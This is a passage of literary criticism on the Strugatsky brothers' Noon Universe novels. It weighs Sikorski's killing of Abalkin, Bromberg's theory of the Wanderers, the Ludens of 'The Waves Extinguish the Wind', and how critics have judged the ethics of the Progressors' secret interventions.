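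No examination can clear a suspect either, because Sikorski imagines a being who passes every physical and mental test and sincerely believes himself human. Thirty-nine years of medical observation therefore cannot help Abalkin, though any odd behaviour counts against him.

On the first afternoon, before he has met anybody, Kammerer finds an ordinary explanation for Abalkin's odd behaviour. He thinks that a Progressor close to a breakdown, sick of his work and back home after eighteen years, would avoid the authorities and go to his old teacher for comfort. Abalkin also has good reason to think that somebody has been lying to him, and a man in that position will ask people what they know rather than report to the office he suspects. Sikorski takes the evasion as a sign that the programme has started, although the secrecy would have been enough to make Abalkin evasive.

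Sikorski had choices besides shooting Abalkin or doing nothing. Earth could have told the foundlings the truth when they grew up. Sikorski could have taken the case of discs off the planet before Abalkin got near it, instead of leaving it in the museum as bait. He may have had reason to fear moving it, but he was willing to carry it across a room. On the night of the ambush he thought an arrest was feasible if Kammerer made it, since he was too old to do it himself. At the end he sent Kammerer after Abalkin and waited in the museum alone, with only the pistol to stop Abalkin if he came.

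### In Sikorski's defence

The strongest defence of Sikorski starts with the birthmarks. They prove that whoever made the embryos put a hidden programme in them, which stayed dormant for ten years and then, on time and without the children's knowledge, produced marks that matched an object outside their bodies. That programme was harmless, but it gave Sikorski some reason to suspect a second one.

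He also went thirty-nine years without acting on bare suspicion. If he had followed the crude sum, he would have killed thirteen babies. In the end he seems to have followed a narrower rule, that a foundling who comes back to Earth and reaches for his own disc must not be allowed to touch it. The rule could only ever apply to at most thirteen people, so it doesn't justify killing Bromberg or anyone else who is merely a nuisance. It also doesn't require a precise probability, only the judgement that this act is uniquely dangerous and its result irreversible.

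No one can give a critic well-founded odds for something that has never happened before, and a security service that waited for them would be useless against every new danger. Earth gave Sikorski the job of worrying about the Wanderers so that ten billion people wouldn't have to. He is not a fanatic, and he doesn't enjoy acting on suspicion.

This is a serious defence, and it makes Sikorski tragic rather than stupid, but it is not enough. A rule that a man be killed for touching an object is tolerable only if he knows the rule and understands the reason for it, and Earth had spent Abalkin's whole life making sure that he wouldn't. The rule also became urgent only because Sikorski left the disc within Abalkin's reach. Even if it was right to stop Abalkin at the last moment, Sikorski shares the blame with the others who set up the situation.

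### A habit from other planets

Sikorski learned his readiness to shoot as a Progressor. Kammerer says that most people on Earth can't grasp that some situations leave no room for compromise. A Progressor learns to divide people into "ours" and "theirs", and to act first and investigate afterwards. People on Earth admire Progressors for this, with some alarm and a little distaste.

Kozlov builds his reading on this passage. He borrows Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault's idea that methods of rule developed in colonies tend to return to the ruling country. Sikorski, who killed on Saraksh, now kills on Earth. Kozlov calls this the only murder the Strugatskys describe in their utopia, and doubts that anyone there without a Progressor's past could have committed it.

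The argument suits Sikorski very well, since he himself presents the case as Saraksh over again. It can't be the whole explanation, because Kammerer went through the same school, describes its lessons approvingly, and still tries to get Abalkin off the planet alive. Abalkin has more experience under cover than is good for anyone, and he kills nobody on Earth. (Kozlov also notes that 1979 was the year in which Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The magazine *Znanie – sila* began printing the novel that September and the troops went in at the end of December, so it can hardly be a comment on the invasion.)

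Kozlov goes too far when he compares the shooting to the Holocaust and the Red Terror as a killing for origin alone. Origin made Abalkin a suspect, but Sikorski let him live until he came back and went to the museum, and Kornei, who has the same origin, was not killed. The comparison partly fits the start of the affair, because Abalkin was under suspicion before he was born and nothing he did could have ended it.

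### Boris Strugatsky's answer

In the novel, the brothers deliberately left open whether Abalkin had a programme. Boris said in later interviews that Abalkin had none and was an ordinary man, a victim of circumstances. By Boris's account, he learned by chance that he was banned from Earth, came back to find out who he was, and went to the museum at the end only to see Maya Glumova. There he was surprised to notice a disc with the sign he had on his arm.

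Some readers reply that details in the text contradict this. The marks do need explaining, but they show a connection with the Wanderers, not a plan to do harm. Kozlov calls Abalkin innocent but concedes, in light of the next novel, that Sikorski's fears had some basis. Tereshchenko argues that the science fiction of this period often lets a reader understand the same character in several incompatible ways, an effect he calls parallax. On that view, an author who gives the solution in an interview is adding one more reading to a book designed to have several.

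How we judge the shooting depends largely on whether COMCON-2 simply stands for the KGB. Kozlov points out that Bromberg calls it a stinking "office", the usual Russian nickname for the secret police. Writing about *Hard to Be a God* in *The Poetics of Censorship*, Gomel (1995) explains that allegory steers readers towards a single hidden meaning, while readers of science fiction are meant to take its world literally. As allegory, the shooting is easy to judge, because the Soviet secret police notoriously killed people over imaginary plots. Taken literally, it happens in a galaxy where the Wanderers exist and really did make the container, so Sikorski's reasons deserve serious consideration.

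Sikorski loses the argument on the literal reading too, even without Boris's explanation. He has to be judged on what he could know when he fired, and the later discovery of a programme would only have made him lucky. But Boris does point out that Sikorski set out the detonators for the ambush in Maya Glumova's workshop. This weakens the last and most damning piece of evidence, Abalkin's walk to the museum, because he would have gone there whether he was under alien control or just wanted to see her.

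## Humanity as the object of intervention: The Waves Extinguish the Wind

In 2199, twenty-one years after Sikorski shot Abalkin, COMCON-2 is still looking for the Wanderers. Most people on Earth find this faintly ridiculous and call the fear behind it Sikorski syndrome. Maxim Kammerer now directs the search. Much of the work falls to Toivo Glumov, a former Progressor and the son of Maya Glumova, whom Abalkin had loved. The two men want to know whether somebody is intervening on Earth as Earth's Progressors have intervened on Giganda and Saraksh.

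In *The Waves Extinguish the Wind*, Kammerer tells the story at eighty-nine through reports, letters and recordings, interspersed with his own memories. The magazine *Znanie – sila* serialized the novel in 1985 and 1986, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

The brothers had put human beings in this position long before. In one of the stories in *Noon*, a zoologist is attaching transmitters to septopods, squid-like animals that have started crawling out of the water, to track their movements. His receiver picks up another signal nearby, from Leonid Gorbovsky, who explains rather apologetically that he has been emitting radio waves since he came back from an expedition. Gorbovsky doesn't expect aliens to attack, but he is afraid that they will turn out to be immeasurably higher than people, and that humanity, so proud of everything it has made, will be humiliated as never before.

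### Bromberg's memorandum

Isaac Bromberg, who used to accuse COMCON-2 of keeping too many secrets, wrote the theory it now works from. His memorandum sets out what a Progressor working on humanity would want and how to catch one.

Bromberg begins with a law of history, that every intelligent species moves from savagery and mutual distrust towards as much unity as its members can reach while remaining individuals. He calls this evolution of the first order. Afterwards a species can stop, satisfied with itself, or go on to evolution of the second order, in which it plans and directs its own development. This second evolution ends in what he calls the Monocosm, a union of minds whose members live about as long as stars and are at home anywhere in the universe. In his view, this is how they came to be called Wanderers.

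He then reasons that such beings could hardly help thinking their own way of life the only right one, and that it would pain them to see separate, lonely minds. Their motto would be to create without destroying. But they could do nothing useful for a species still at war with itself, and would have to wait until it had formed a single society. It follows that Earth's Progressors, by pushing feudal kingdoms towards communism, are preparing them for somebody else's intervention.

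Bromberg knows of three civilizations that consider themselves successful. The Leonidans live in union with nature and hardly change. The Tagorans put three quarters of their resources into studying the harm each new discovery might do. Human beings are still developing and can develop in the wrong direction, which makes them the most likely to receive a visit.

Bromberg expects the visitors to look for suitable individuals, prepare them and take them in, rather than hurry the whole species along. Probably few people would be suitable. He sums up in four sentences, each of which repeats the one before and adds something worse. He predicts that humanity will split into two unequal parts, that the split will follow some characteristic nobody on Earth can identify, that the smaller part will overtake the larger for ever, and that a civilization entirely foreign to humanity will have caused this.

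Such work ought to leave traces. He suggests watching for mass phobias, new messianic teachings, people with strange abilities, unexplained disappearances, and talents that appear suddenly. He also recommends watching herd animals, as well as the Golovans and Tagorans living on Earth, who notice alien things sooner than humans do.

Much of this is guesswork about beings nobody has met, and Bromberg's Wanderers look suspiciously like the people of his own Earth. Both are sure of their own way of life, distressed by other people's backwardness and anxious to avoid bloodshed. His list of traces is also far too broad. Some phobias, prophets and disappearances will always occur among ten billion people, so a service using this list would always find matches.

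The memorandum does contain one prediction that an investigator could use. If somebody is selecting individuals, each of the strange incidents should divide people into those who react one way and those who react another.

### Penguins, injections and slime

Glumov's cases fit this pattern quite well. SF in Translation's *The Waves Extinguish the Wind by Arkady & Boris Strugatsky*, a review of the 2023 English edition, describes three of them.

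Penguin syndrome is named after the type of spaceship on which some of its victims had travelled. Victims dream that they are floating in empty space, "helpless and powerless, lonely and forgotten by everyone", while radiation burns them and their bones melt. Afterwards they are terrified of space. One theory is that the Wanderers want to discourage people from going any further into it.

Fukamization is a course of injections, developed by the sisters Natalia and Hosiko Fukami, that strengthens a baby's immunity and helps the body cope with harsh conditions, including those in space. For years the law required it for every newborn. Then mothers all over the world began to refuse it, for no reason Glumov can find, and the authorities made it voluntary.

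In the third case, a crowd of soft, slimy creatures invades Malaya Pesha, a small northern settlement, at night. The inhabitants run for the null-transporter, a machine that carries people instantly from place to place. Only an old woman and a teenage boy feel no disgust, and the woman is sorry for the creatures. Glumov concludes that the Wanderers staged the invasion to find out who likes aliens.

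Any of these could have an innocent explanation. People have refused medical treatment for their children without alien influence, and a frightening dream may spread because people talk about it. The incident at Malaya Pesha is harder to dismiss, since somebody must have made the creatures. Even there, Glumov can show only that somebody arranged a test, and he attributes it to the Wanderers because he was already looking for them.

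He also looks into a visit by the Sorcerer, the mutants' sage from Saraksh. The Sorcerer comes to Earth, visits an institute in Kharkov that studies people with unusual mental powers, and leaves within a day. TV Tropes suggests that he sensed the Wanderers, but it later becomes clear that he would have sensed something else at the institute.

### The gods who came without asking

Glumov's wife, Asya, thinks his job has warped him. In one of their arguments, he tells her that nobody in the service expects the Wanderers to do harm, but they fear the Wanderers will start doing good on Earth according to their own idea of it. Asya replies that good is always good.

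Glumov answers from his three years as a Progressor. He says he brought people nothing but good and they hated him for it. "And they were within their rights," he adds, because "the gods came without asking permission". Nobody had called for them, and they worked in secret because they knew mortals would either not understand their aims or not accept them.

People usually defend secret help by saying that those it helps are too ignorant to judge it. Glumov gives the example of a feudal slave in Arkanar who cannot understand what communism is, but he adds a clever burgher, living three hundred years later, who understands it perfectly well and recoils from it in horror. Education would not remove the burgher's objection, so a Progressor who goes ahead anyway is overruling him and can't claim to be acting on his behalf until he knows better.

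Because the supposed visitors came uninvited and in secret, Glumov concludes that they think they know better than humans what humans need and are certain that humans would refuse. He says he doesn't want that, and gives no further reason.

The second conclusion doesn't quite follow. A helper might also hide to protect himself, or to keep people from waiting for him to solve everything, as Arata waited for Rumata. Secrecy can also be temporary. But none of these reasons requires him to hide from everyone forever, and the longer he hides without asking anyone, the more likely it is that he expects a refusal.

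The complaint also has some limits. Gag was dying when Kornei took him to Earth, and a doctor doesn't need an invitation to treat an unconscious man. Glumov is talking about people who are awake and have opinions. He knows more about their position than almost anyone in the cycle, since he used to be a Progressor and now expects to be subject to intervention himself.

Glumov's response to the threat is less thoughtful. When he and Kammerer report to Gorbovsky and Gennady Komov, now one of Earth's leading men, Glumov declares that this is no time for ceremony and that humanity will have to give up some of the achievements of its higher humanism. He argues that since humanity is dealing with Progressors, it must behave like them, and he wants to use every method the service has, from planting agents to examining people's minds by force.

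Glumov resents gods for interfering with people, yet he proposes to read his fellow citizens' minds against their will. He doesn't yet know who the suspects are, so the forced examinations would include many people who had done nothing. Sikorski reasoned in much the same way, although Glumov at least says it aloud to people who can refuse.

Gorbovsky, who is very old and seems to be dying mainly because he has lost interest in living, cannot picture the Wanderers as Progressors. This is the closest he comes to judging the Progressors' work as a whole. Disguises, staged incidents and secret recruitment are the methods of a civilization not very far ahead of those it wants to improve. He finds it hard to believe that beings so much older would still use them, and the people responsible do turn out to come from Earth.

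### One in a hundred thousand

They are the Ludens, a name that plays on *lyudi*, the Russian word for people; *Homo ludens*, man the player; and *nelyudi*, non-humans, of which it is nearly an anagram. One of them, Daniil Logovenko, works at the institute in Kharkov. He explains himself to Gorbovsky and Komov in a conversation that survives as a recording with gaps.

Ludens are born to human parents and grow up as human beings. They carry a dormant system in the brain and body, which Logovenko calls the third impulse system. Once somebody awakens it, they acquire a different consciousness and powers that they can't explain to anyone who lacks them. At most one person in a hundred thousand has this system. On an Earth of ten billion people, that would make

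10,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100,000 possible Ludens.

This is the upper limit, and far fewer people have made the change. The figure helps to explain why the Ludens went to so much trouble. Among fifty people at a place like Malaya Pesha, the chance that even one had the system would be about one in two thousand, so frightening villages at random would be a hopeless way to find recruits. The institute was a better place to look because people with odd abilities came to it voluntarily. Fukamization seems to destroy the dormant system in babies, which would give the Ludens a strong motive to turn mothers against it.

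Bromberg was therefore right in three of his four claims. Humanity is splitting into unequal parts along a line nobody had noticed, and the smaller part is leaving the larger behind, but no foreign civilization is involved. COMCON-2 had spent decades watching for outsiders, while the people it was looking for were humans who had gone to the same schools as its inspectors.

Gorbovsky has feared humiliation by aliens since his youth, and now it has come through people's children and colleagues. Surprisingly, he finds the news so interesting that he gets better.

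Logovenko explains the secrecy by saying that the split looks like humanity separating into a higher and a lower race, and he can think of nothing more repulsive. He considers the comparison false, but he sees that people will feel humiliated when one of them passes a limit that a hundred thousand cannot, and that the one who passes it will feel guilty. His group has tried for years to find a way to soften this. The group is small, and he says that nine out of ten Ludens take no interest in humanity or its fate.

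This is a kinder motive than the one Glumov suspected, though it doesn't answer his complaint. The Ludens did think they knew best what people could bear to hear. They also experimented on people and altered some minds, which can't have been necessary to spare anyone's feelings. They ask for consent only from people who can become Ludens, who are told the truth and may refuse. They told the old woman at Malaya Pesha nothing, though she was part of a test.

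Earth has weak grounds for indignation over the Ludens' possible interference with fukamization, since its own law had every newborn injected for decades, whatever the mother thought. If the Ludens started the movement against the procedure, they used manipulation to give parents a choice that the World Council had denied them. The parents may well have wanted that choice, but they did not know who wanted them to have it or why.

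### What Glumov chose

Tests show that Glumov has the third impulse system himself, but he refuses to use it. He tells Kammerer that he is a human being and doesn't want to be anything else, and that he doesn't want the people he loves and respects to seem like children to him. Later he writes that the enemy of mankind keeps whispering that only a complete idiot would turn down superconsciousness and power over the universe. He expects that nothing human will be left in him once the Ludens have changed him.

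Glumov eventually joins the Ludens, partly to serve as humanity's ambassador among them. He keeps in touch at first, but his visits become rarer and then stop, and Kammerer comes to believe that he has simply forgotten the people he left behind. Kammerer writes his memoir because somebody has suggested that Glumov was a Luden all along, planted in COMCON-2, and he wants people to know that his friend was sincere.

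The plan to make Glumov an ambassador was bad, though it is easy to see why two intelligence officers liked it. An ambassador has to keep caring about the country that sent him, but the service was relying on Glumov's loyalty to survive a change that he expected to destroy it. Nobody could reverse that change, although Earth can reverse the conditioning it gives its ordinary Progressors.

It is difficult to say whether he chose well from his own point of view. He may be very happy as a Luden, but the change would have produced that happiness, so it can't show that he was right to make it. His earlier horror isn't decisive either. He was judging a life that he had no means of imagining, as the burgher in his own example was not. (A child who is told about adult pleasures usually thinks them dull.)

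Asya's claim on Glumov is easier to assess. She was his wife before the change, and she could not become a Luden herself. He knew what he was likely to turn into and what that would do to her, and he hesitated because he took this seriously. If he was wrong to go, it was mainly because of people like her.

### Grown children

Logovenko compares a Luden's usual attitude to a human being with that of a very busy and experienced adult to a nice but extremely tiresome small child. He then asks his listeners to apply this to a Luden and his father, his best friend or his teacher, a passage that TV Tropes also highlights. Gorbovsky adds a Luden and the woman he loves, and Logovenko agrees that these are tragedies.

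Comparing humans to small children captures how the Ludens feel about them but doesn't help settle what the Ludens owe them. Adults owe small children a great deal, and put up with them partly because they will grow up. Humans will not grow into Ludens, and they are the ones who raised the Ludens. A better comparison might be with clever children who leave a village for university and find they can no longer talk to their parents about anything that interests them. By that comparison, the Ludens have no duty to stay, but they owe humans honesty about where they are going and an occasional visit, and they should not experiment on them.

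By this standard, the Ludens' departure isn't a betrayal in itself. Nobody would have a right to keep Glumov human by force, and if COMCON-2 tried, it would be doing what Glumov once proposed. The secret experiments are a betrayal, or at least an abuse, because the Ludens carried them out on people who had trusted them as colleagues and doctors. Forgetting their old friends is somewhere in between. It would be contemptible in a human, but perhaps a Luden can't stay interested in human affairs, just as an adult like Kammerer couldn't stay interested in children's games.

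The Ludens' emergence could be called progress because Earth had long wanted something like it. Sheila's generation in *Noon* already dreamed of an all-powerful human being. The last story in that book has an even closer forerunner. Gorbovsky tells his friends about a stranger who once appeared on his damaged ship, claimed to be their distant descendant, and put things right. Unlike that stranger, who had come back to encourage them, the Ludens don't return. They have the powers Sheila hoped for, but she had presumably imagined that everybody would get them.

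The third impulse system undermines the hope on which the utopia rested. The brothers' High Theory of Upbringing assumed that good teachers could find something remarkable in every child, but no teacher can find the third impulse system in a child who lacks it. An ordinary person can admire a greater physicist and still think that their grandchildren might catch up with different schooling. Schooling can't close this gap, because only about one person in a hundred thousand is born with the system.

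Most of the Ludens seem indifferent to humanity, the one possibility that Glumov's complaint left out. He feared guardians who would care too much. Humanity is hurt, though it has received more or less what Doctor Budakh asked of Rumata, a superior power that leaves it to go its own way. Most people lose only the belief that they were the best thing Earth had produced. Few lose someone they would miss. If every possible Luden left twenty such people behind, two million would be bereaved, or one person in five thousand.

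### What nobody learns about the Wanderers

The discovery of the Ludens, later called the Great Revelation, removes most of the evidence that Glumov had collected against the Wanderers. Other suspicions about them remain, because nobody has explained the container from which Abalkin and Kornei came or found the billions of people who left the planet Hope.

No one knows why human beings have a third impulse system. Logovenko thinks an ancient mutation is the most likely explanation. He also admits that the human mind contains other dormant systems, and that not even the Ludens know what would happen if someone awakened them. There is no more evidence in the novel that the Wanderers planted these systems in prehistory than there was for Abalkin's programme. If they did, and are waiting for the results, the fourth of Bromberg's sentences could still be true.

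Some readers go further and treat Ludens and Wanderers as the same beings at different stages. Bromberg did predict that the people selected would become Wanderers, but he was describing candidates for a union of minds, and the Ludens don't seem to have joined one. They apparently live separately, and Logovenko's friends disagree with the other nine tenths of the Ludens about whether humans are worth their attention.

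The novel's epigraph is a remark by an invented writer, D. Strogov, that to understand is to simplify. The remark applies to everyone who has a theory of the Wanderers. Sikorski reduced them to an enemy and Bromberg reduced them to missionaries, though neither had ever seen one.

### Two unequal parts

The brothers had been working towards such a split for years. Kamill, the last of the Baker's Dozen in *Far Rainbow*, may be an early hint of it. They came closer in *The Ugly Swans*, written in the late 1960s and set outside the Noon Universe. In a town where it never stops raining, the children have grown cleverer and colder than their parents under the influence of sick-looking outcasts from a leper colony. One day the children walk out. The parents panic and flee, the town dissolves, and the sun comes out over a new world. The hero, a hard-drinking writer called Victor Banev, is on the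 children's side and finds the new world beautiful, but his last thought is that he must remember to go back.

Glumov might have made himself the same promise. Banev has the advantage that nobody has altered his mind and he still likes the people he would return to.

In *Burdened with Evil* (1988), the brothers' last novel together, the minority has no special powers. Idle young people have set up a camp called Flora near a provincial town, and the townspeople want to drive them out. A teacher defends them, although he doesn't share their views and has little chance of winning. He thinks a majority has no right to get rid of people merely because it can't see what they are for. Here the majority is the dangerous group, and ordinary townspeople have the fault that Glumov found in the gods, a certainty about what is good for others.

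These books don't form a doctrine. The children in *The Ugly Swans* get their advantage from teaching, the Ludens get theirs from an accident of birth, and the members of Flora have none that their neighbours would recognise. But in each book a group stops wanting what the rest of society wants, and the Strugatskys show more interest in the people left behind than in those who go. Rumata and Kornei had greater powers than the people around them and assumed they should use those powers to help. By the 1980s the Strugatskys no longer assumed this, even on the Earth where they would have liked to live.

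### White Queen

The Strugatskys planned one more book about that Earth, *White Ferz* (or *White Queen*), in which Kammerer would reach the center of the Island Empire on Saraksh. The only source for the plan is Boris, who described it after Arkady's death.

The Empire would have turned out to consist of three circles. Sadists, murderers and thugs live in the outermost circle, where force is the only law. They do the Empire's fighting, which is all that foreigners see of the Empire. Ordinary people, neither very good nor very bad, live in the middle. At the centre is a warm, free, friendly society of talented people who spend their lives on creative work, and it looks very much like the world of *Noon*. Society moves everyone born in the Empire into the circle that suits their character, gently or, if necessary, roughly.

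The Empire has made the split among people into a system of government. This is an ugly answer to the question, left open in *Noon*, of what to do with people whom the schools fail to make good. The Empire doesn't expect to improve anybody. It puts its worst people on the coast, where their victims are mostly foreigners and one another. The inhabitants of the centre can be kind and generous because they never meet the people on the coast.

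Boris said that the book's final remark was to close both Kammerer's story and the whole cycle, and he wondered whether it was an epitaph for the Noon world or a sentence passed on it. The speaker is a man of the Empire, who has his own reasons for thinking that a decent society needs an outer circle. When Kammerer tells him about Earth, which has none, the man replies that no world can be built like that. He says such a world could only have been invented, and he is afraid that his friend has been living in a world that somebody made up, before him and without him, and has never suspected it.

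## How critics and readers have judged the Progressors

Soviet film officials, liberal journalists, a former mayor of Moscow and several literary scholars have disagreed about whether the Progressors do any good and whom they are supposed to represent. Tereshchenko sorts the critics since 1989 into two camps. One admires the Progressors as reformers of backward societies, and some of its members approve of revolutionary violence. The other sees them as people who talk about freedom but behave like tyrants. He mostly sympathises with the second camp.

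### Exporting revolution

The charge that Progressors export revolution came from the Soviet film industry. An official committee rejected Arkady's screenplay of *The Kid from Hell*. In 1989 the film scholar Valerii Fomin quoted the committee's report, signed by Dmitrii Orlov, in an article attacking such bans. Tereshchenko dates the script to 1973, but the report uses the word "progressors", so it probably comes from the end of the 1970s or later.

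Orlov rejected as false the idea that people from Earth may interfere in the internal affairs of other planets. He disliked the plan to save Giganda's scientists and complained that the script never quite cleared the Progressors of espionage. He thought keeping Gag on Earth against his will was a way of exporting ideas, though he couldn't tell which ideas Gag had taken home. He also wanted to know which classes were fighting the war, because without an answer the film's hostility to war might turn into pacifism.

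Some of this criticism is good, since Progressors are spies and Gag did not ask to come to Earth. But Orlov's demands conflict, because he wanted Earth to keep out of other people's quarrels and also wanted the film to take sides in one. He may simply have been nervous that a film in which kindly communists secretly settle the future of a weaker country could have looked like a comment on the Soviet Union sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

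The Polish historian Dziuba (2025) has since made the comparison openly. *Progresorzy. Kosmiczna ekspansja komunizmu w sowieckiej fantastyce naukowej* starts from Lenin's hope in 1920 that the Bolsheviks would march west through Poland to join a German revolution, then follows the export of communism through half a century of Soviet science fiction. In Alexei Tolstoy's *Aelita* (1923), a former Red soldier lands on Mars and almost at once wants the Martians to sign a paper joining the Russian federation. In Sergei Snegov's *People Like Gods* (first two volumes 1966 and 1968), Earth builds three hundred great warships and forces a hostile species to disarm. Dziuba argues that the theme faded when the Party under Leonid Brezhnev stopped promising communism by a given date.

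He considers the Strugatskys far better writers than the others, but thinks they shared the assumption that backward peoples should reach communism with Earth's help. In a memoir passage that Tereshchenko quotes, Boris admits that in their early years the brothers, like any politically literate Soviet citizen, regarded intervention as a duty. The usual example was Mongolia, which Soviet help had supposedly taken straight from feudalism to socialism.

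The comparison works less well for what the Progressors bring. Rumata doesn't teach anyone communism. Dziuba recounts that on Giganda the soldiers on both sides throw down their weapons and go home, the duke flees, and the emperor is killed by his own men. He extrapolates that the inhabitants could now build communism in due course, but peace would be worth having even if they never did.

His comparison is more convincing on methods. As any great power might, Kornei's people keep files on how the leaders of both countries make policy and amuse themselves, and one of their agents runs a royal household.

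In Albert Valentinov's *The Planet of the Harpies* (1977), another book in Dziuba's survey, "civilisers" go to a Stone Age people. They frighten a sorcerer by making trees fly and dropping two deer carcasses from the sky, which is much cruder than anything Rumata tries. Yet one of them remarks that the natives won't repeat Earth's history and have been going their own way from the start, an idea the Strugatskys' professionals cannot accept because they trust basis theory.

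### How much force

Admirers of the Progressors tend to like Maxim best. In 2001 the journalist Leonid Radzikhovskii, quoted by Tereshchenko, wrote that Maxim had looked for the damned Centre of the totalitarian system to destroy it, and that "Progressor" Andrei Sakharov had found and destroyed it. Sakharov, a physicist who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later became the country's best-known dissident.

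The comparison with Sakharov is a poor fit, though a flattering one. Sakharov was a citizen of the country he wanted to change. He argued with its government in public, under his own name, and was punished for it, and he did not blow anything up. Progressors use false names and come from another world, and most of them can leave.

*Hard to Be a God* itself offers better support for the case for using more force. Dziuba quotes a scene, after Reba has seized power, in which Don Kondor tells Rumata that he should have got rid of Reba. When Rumata asks whether he means killing him, Kondor shouts that he does. He says Rumata should have done something, whether that meant killing Reba, kidnapping him or locking him up. This reads more like a reproach than the permission to kill that Dziuba takes it for, and it comes too late to act on. Still, Kondor, who had counselled centuries of patience, ends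 up agreeing that the Institute did too little.

Gavriil Popov, an economist and Moscow's first freely elected mayor in 1991 and 1992, drew the opposite lesson. He wrote in 2004 that the Strugatskys had condemned Leninism, Islamism, Christianity and every other movement that sets out to improve people. In the passage Tereshchenko quotes, Popov first says that we cannot interfere, then that intervention is inevitable and so must never leave a drop of blood on our hands. He compares this rule to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human being.

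Popov's rule is very close to the Institute's own ban on killing, under which, as Dziuba notes, agents could still secretly supply peasant uprisings. It is hard to see how such uprisings could stay bloodless. A rule like this protects the agents' consciences better than it protects the peasants, because other people still do the killing.

### A new benevolent dictatorship

Suvin's objection applies even to an intervention that succeeds. He reads the brothers' work from 1962 onwards as a conflict between fixed utopian ethics and a history that keeps defeating them. In *Hard to Be a God*, he writes, outside interference cannot free a people "without introducing a new benevolent dictatorship". For Suvin, the true enemy is the conformism and petty selfishness inside each person that make tyranny possible, which no visitor can remove by removing a tyrant. He compares Rumata's dilemma to the one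 in Bertolt Brecht's play *The Measures Taken*, in which communist agitators kill a young comrade whose pity keeps endangering their mission.

Sikorski's career on Saraksh strongly supports Suvin, since he hoped to help the country by becoming one of its dictators. Boris Mezhuev called *The Inhabited Island* a tale of enlightened authoritarianism and, by Tereshchenko's account, in 2009 compared Sikorski with Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief who later led the Soviet Union. The comparison is apt as a description of a type, the clever secret policeman who sees what is wrong with the country and trusts nobody else to fix it. But if it depends on Andropov's time in power, it can't explain the character's origin, because the novel appeared in 1969 and Andropov became leader in 1982.

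One reply to Suvin is that a benevolent dictatorship need not last. The Allies ruled West Germany and Japan after 1945 and then handed them back, though they had first defeated both countries in a war and governed them openly. Another reply is that his argument applies to liberation, not to smaller kinds of help such as getting Budakh out of prison, which didn't require anyone to govern Arkanar.

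In an essay on what he calls the fascism of the Strugatsky brothers, which Šindelář summarises, the Russian writer Yuri Nesterenko criticises Earth itself for its secret police, suppression of dissidents and bans on research. Earth does have secret police and bans on research, but there is less evidence that it suppresses dissidents, since Bromberg spends decades insulting COMCON-2 and remains free. "Fascism" is also an odd word for a society without a leader, an army or any wish for territory. Most of Nesterenko's evidence comes from a novel in which the brothers invite readers to be appalled by it.

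Šindelář puts the worry better when he asks whether a society may create institutions whose purpose requires some of its members to break its moral rules. He says the Strugatskys leave this question open, although the answer seems obvious. In his account, Progressors have to step outside the morality on which Earth's society rests, and most people there feel about them roughly as people now feel about the police, whose work they think necessary but whose company they avoid.

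The conclusion is less obvious than he thinks. Most societies let soldiers and policemen do things that would be crimes for anyone else, and few people conclude that the police should not exist. This is bearable because the exceptions are public and somebody can take the officers to court. The people of Arkanar and Saraksh don't know that Progressors exist, so they can't complain about one.

### The intelligentsia and everybody else

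So far the critics have taken the Progressors as outsiders, whether Soviet or extraterrestrial. Tereshchenko, following the literary scholar Mark Lipovetsky, instead reads the Progressor as the Soviet intelligentsia's picture of itself: an educated person among ignorant people and even more ignorant rulers, who tries to enlighten both and becomes a victim of history.

Unlike the comparison with foreign policy, this explains whom the Progressors choose to save. Rumata smuggles out poets and doctors, and Kornei wants a mathematician, but neither makes a comparable effort for a cook. The explanation also fits Arkady's 1963 letter about a brotherhood of the intelligentsia.

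Tereshchenko sees a colonising side to the picture, since the educated man regards his own country as a backward planet. Dziuba gives a good example, in which Rumata reflects that nearly all the people of Arkanar are not yet human beings in the modern sense, but blanks from which centuries of bloody history will one day carve proud and free people. Dziuba's conclusion that Rumata considers them subhuman is too harsh, because he expects their descendants to be his equals and risks his life for some of them. But thinking of people as raw material makes it easier to decide things for them.

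Gomel traces the same contempt to the way the books are written. She notes that Arkanar is hardly alien. It has monks, barons, horses, camels and chickens, and the brothers never explain why. In her view, these gaps lead readers to look for a hidden meaning. In *Hard to Be a God*, that meaning begins as the history of Nazism and Stalinism but becomes a timeless struggle between a few thinking people and a stupid mass. The novel's colours reflect this struggle. Grey stands for self-satisfied mediocrity and black for terror, and where grey triumphs, black comes to power. White implicitly stands for the intellectuals.

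She adds that this flattered the brothers' main readers, the dissident intelligentsia, who already believed it and enjoyed being in on the secret. She argues that such allegory is authoritarian too, because it invites readers to work hard and then allows them only one answer. An author who does this treats his readers much as Tenin treats the boys in room 18, who think they gave up Venus on their own.

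Gomel finds only "dumb obedience" in the novels of that period, but the depiction of Saraksh partly counters this, since people there obey because of a machine, and Gai Gaal is no fool. However, the machine leaves a small minority able to think, so the old division between those who think and those who obey returns in a new form. Readers still disagree about what Rumata refuses at the end of his conversation with Budakh, so it is also hard to see the book as permitting only one answer. Gomel herself allows that other works are more open, above all *Roadside Picnic* and *The Snail on the Slope*.

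*The Snail on the Slope*, from the second half of the 1960s, is Tereshchenko's main example too. Its hero, Kandid, survived a helicopter crash in an alien forest and now lives among muddled villagers who speak ungrammatically. A civilization of women who have children without men controls the forest. It is wiping out the villagers, and its robots carry off the village women. The civilization would accept Kandid, and he believes that history is on its side and that helping the villagers means holding up progress. He helps them anyway, armed with a scalpel, because he is still bound by morality even if the laws of history are not.

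Kandid, a man from a more advanced world, sides with the backward against progress, which is the reverse of what Progressors do. Tereshchenko is suspicious of his motives, noting that he prefers a village run by men and that the Progressors are nearly all men, and argues that an idea of humanity that leaves women out isn't universal. Arkady gave this suspicion some support in 1987, when he told a writers' seminar in Leningrad that historical truth was on the side of "these disgusting women". But Kandid says he won't join people who regard the villagers as animals and mean to destroy half the population, and that would be a good reason whether those people were women or men.

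Boris later tried to define the intelligentsia without reference to social class. In a passage published in 2003, he defined it as knowledge plus the desire for knowledge, which he said some lecturers lacked and some workers had. This definition is more generous than Arkady's letter, but it leaves open who decides which people have that desire, a decision the Progressors make in the novels.

### What the brothers said about it later

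In *The Waves Extinguish the Wind*, the brothers' last fiction on the subject, Leonid Gorbovsky calls Progressorship a way of weeping over one's own past, because people on Earth can't bear to watch others repeat their mistakes. He also says that a civilization taking it up would be as absurd as Earth starting to train village sextons. Šindelář cites this as a sign that the Strugatskys thought Progressorship did more harm than good. But Gorbovsky uses the comparison to argue that the Wanderers would have outgrown such work, not that the work is dangerous.

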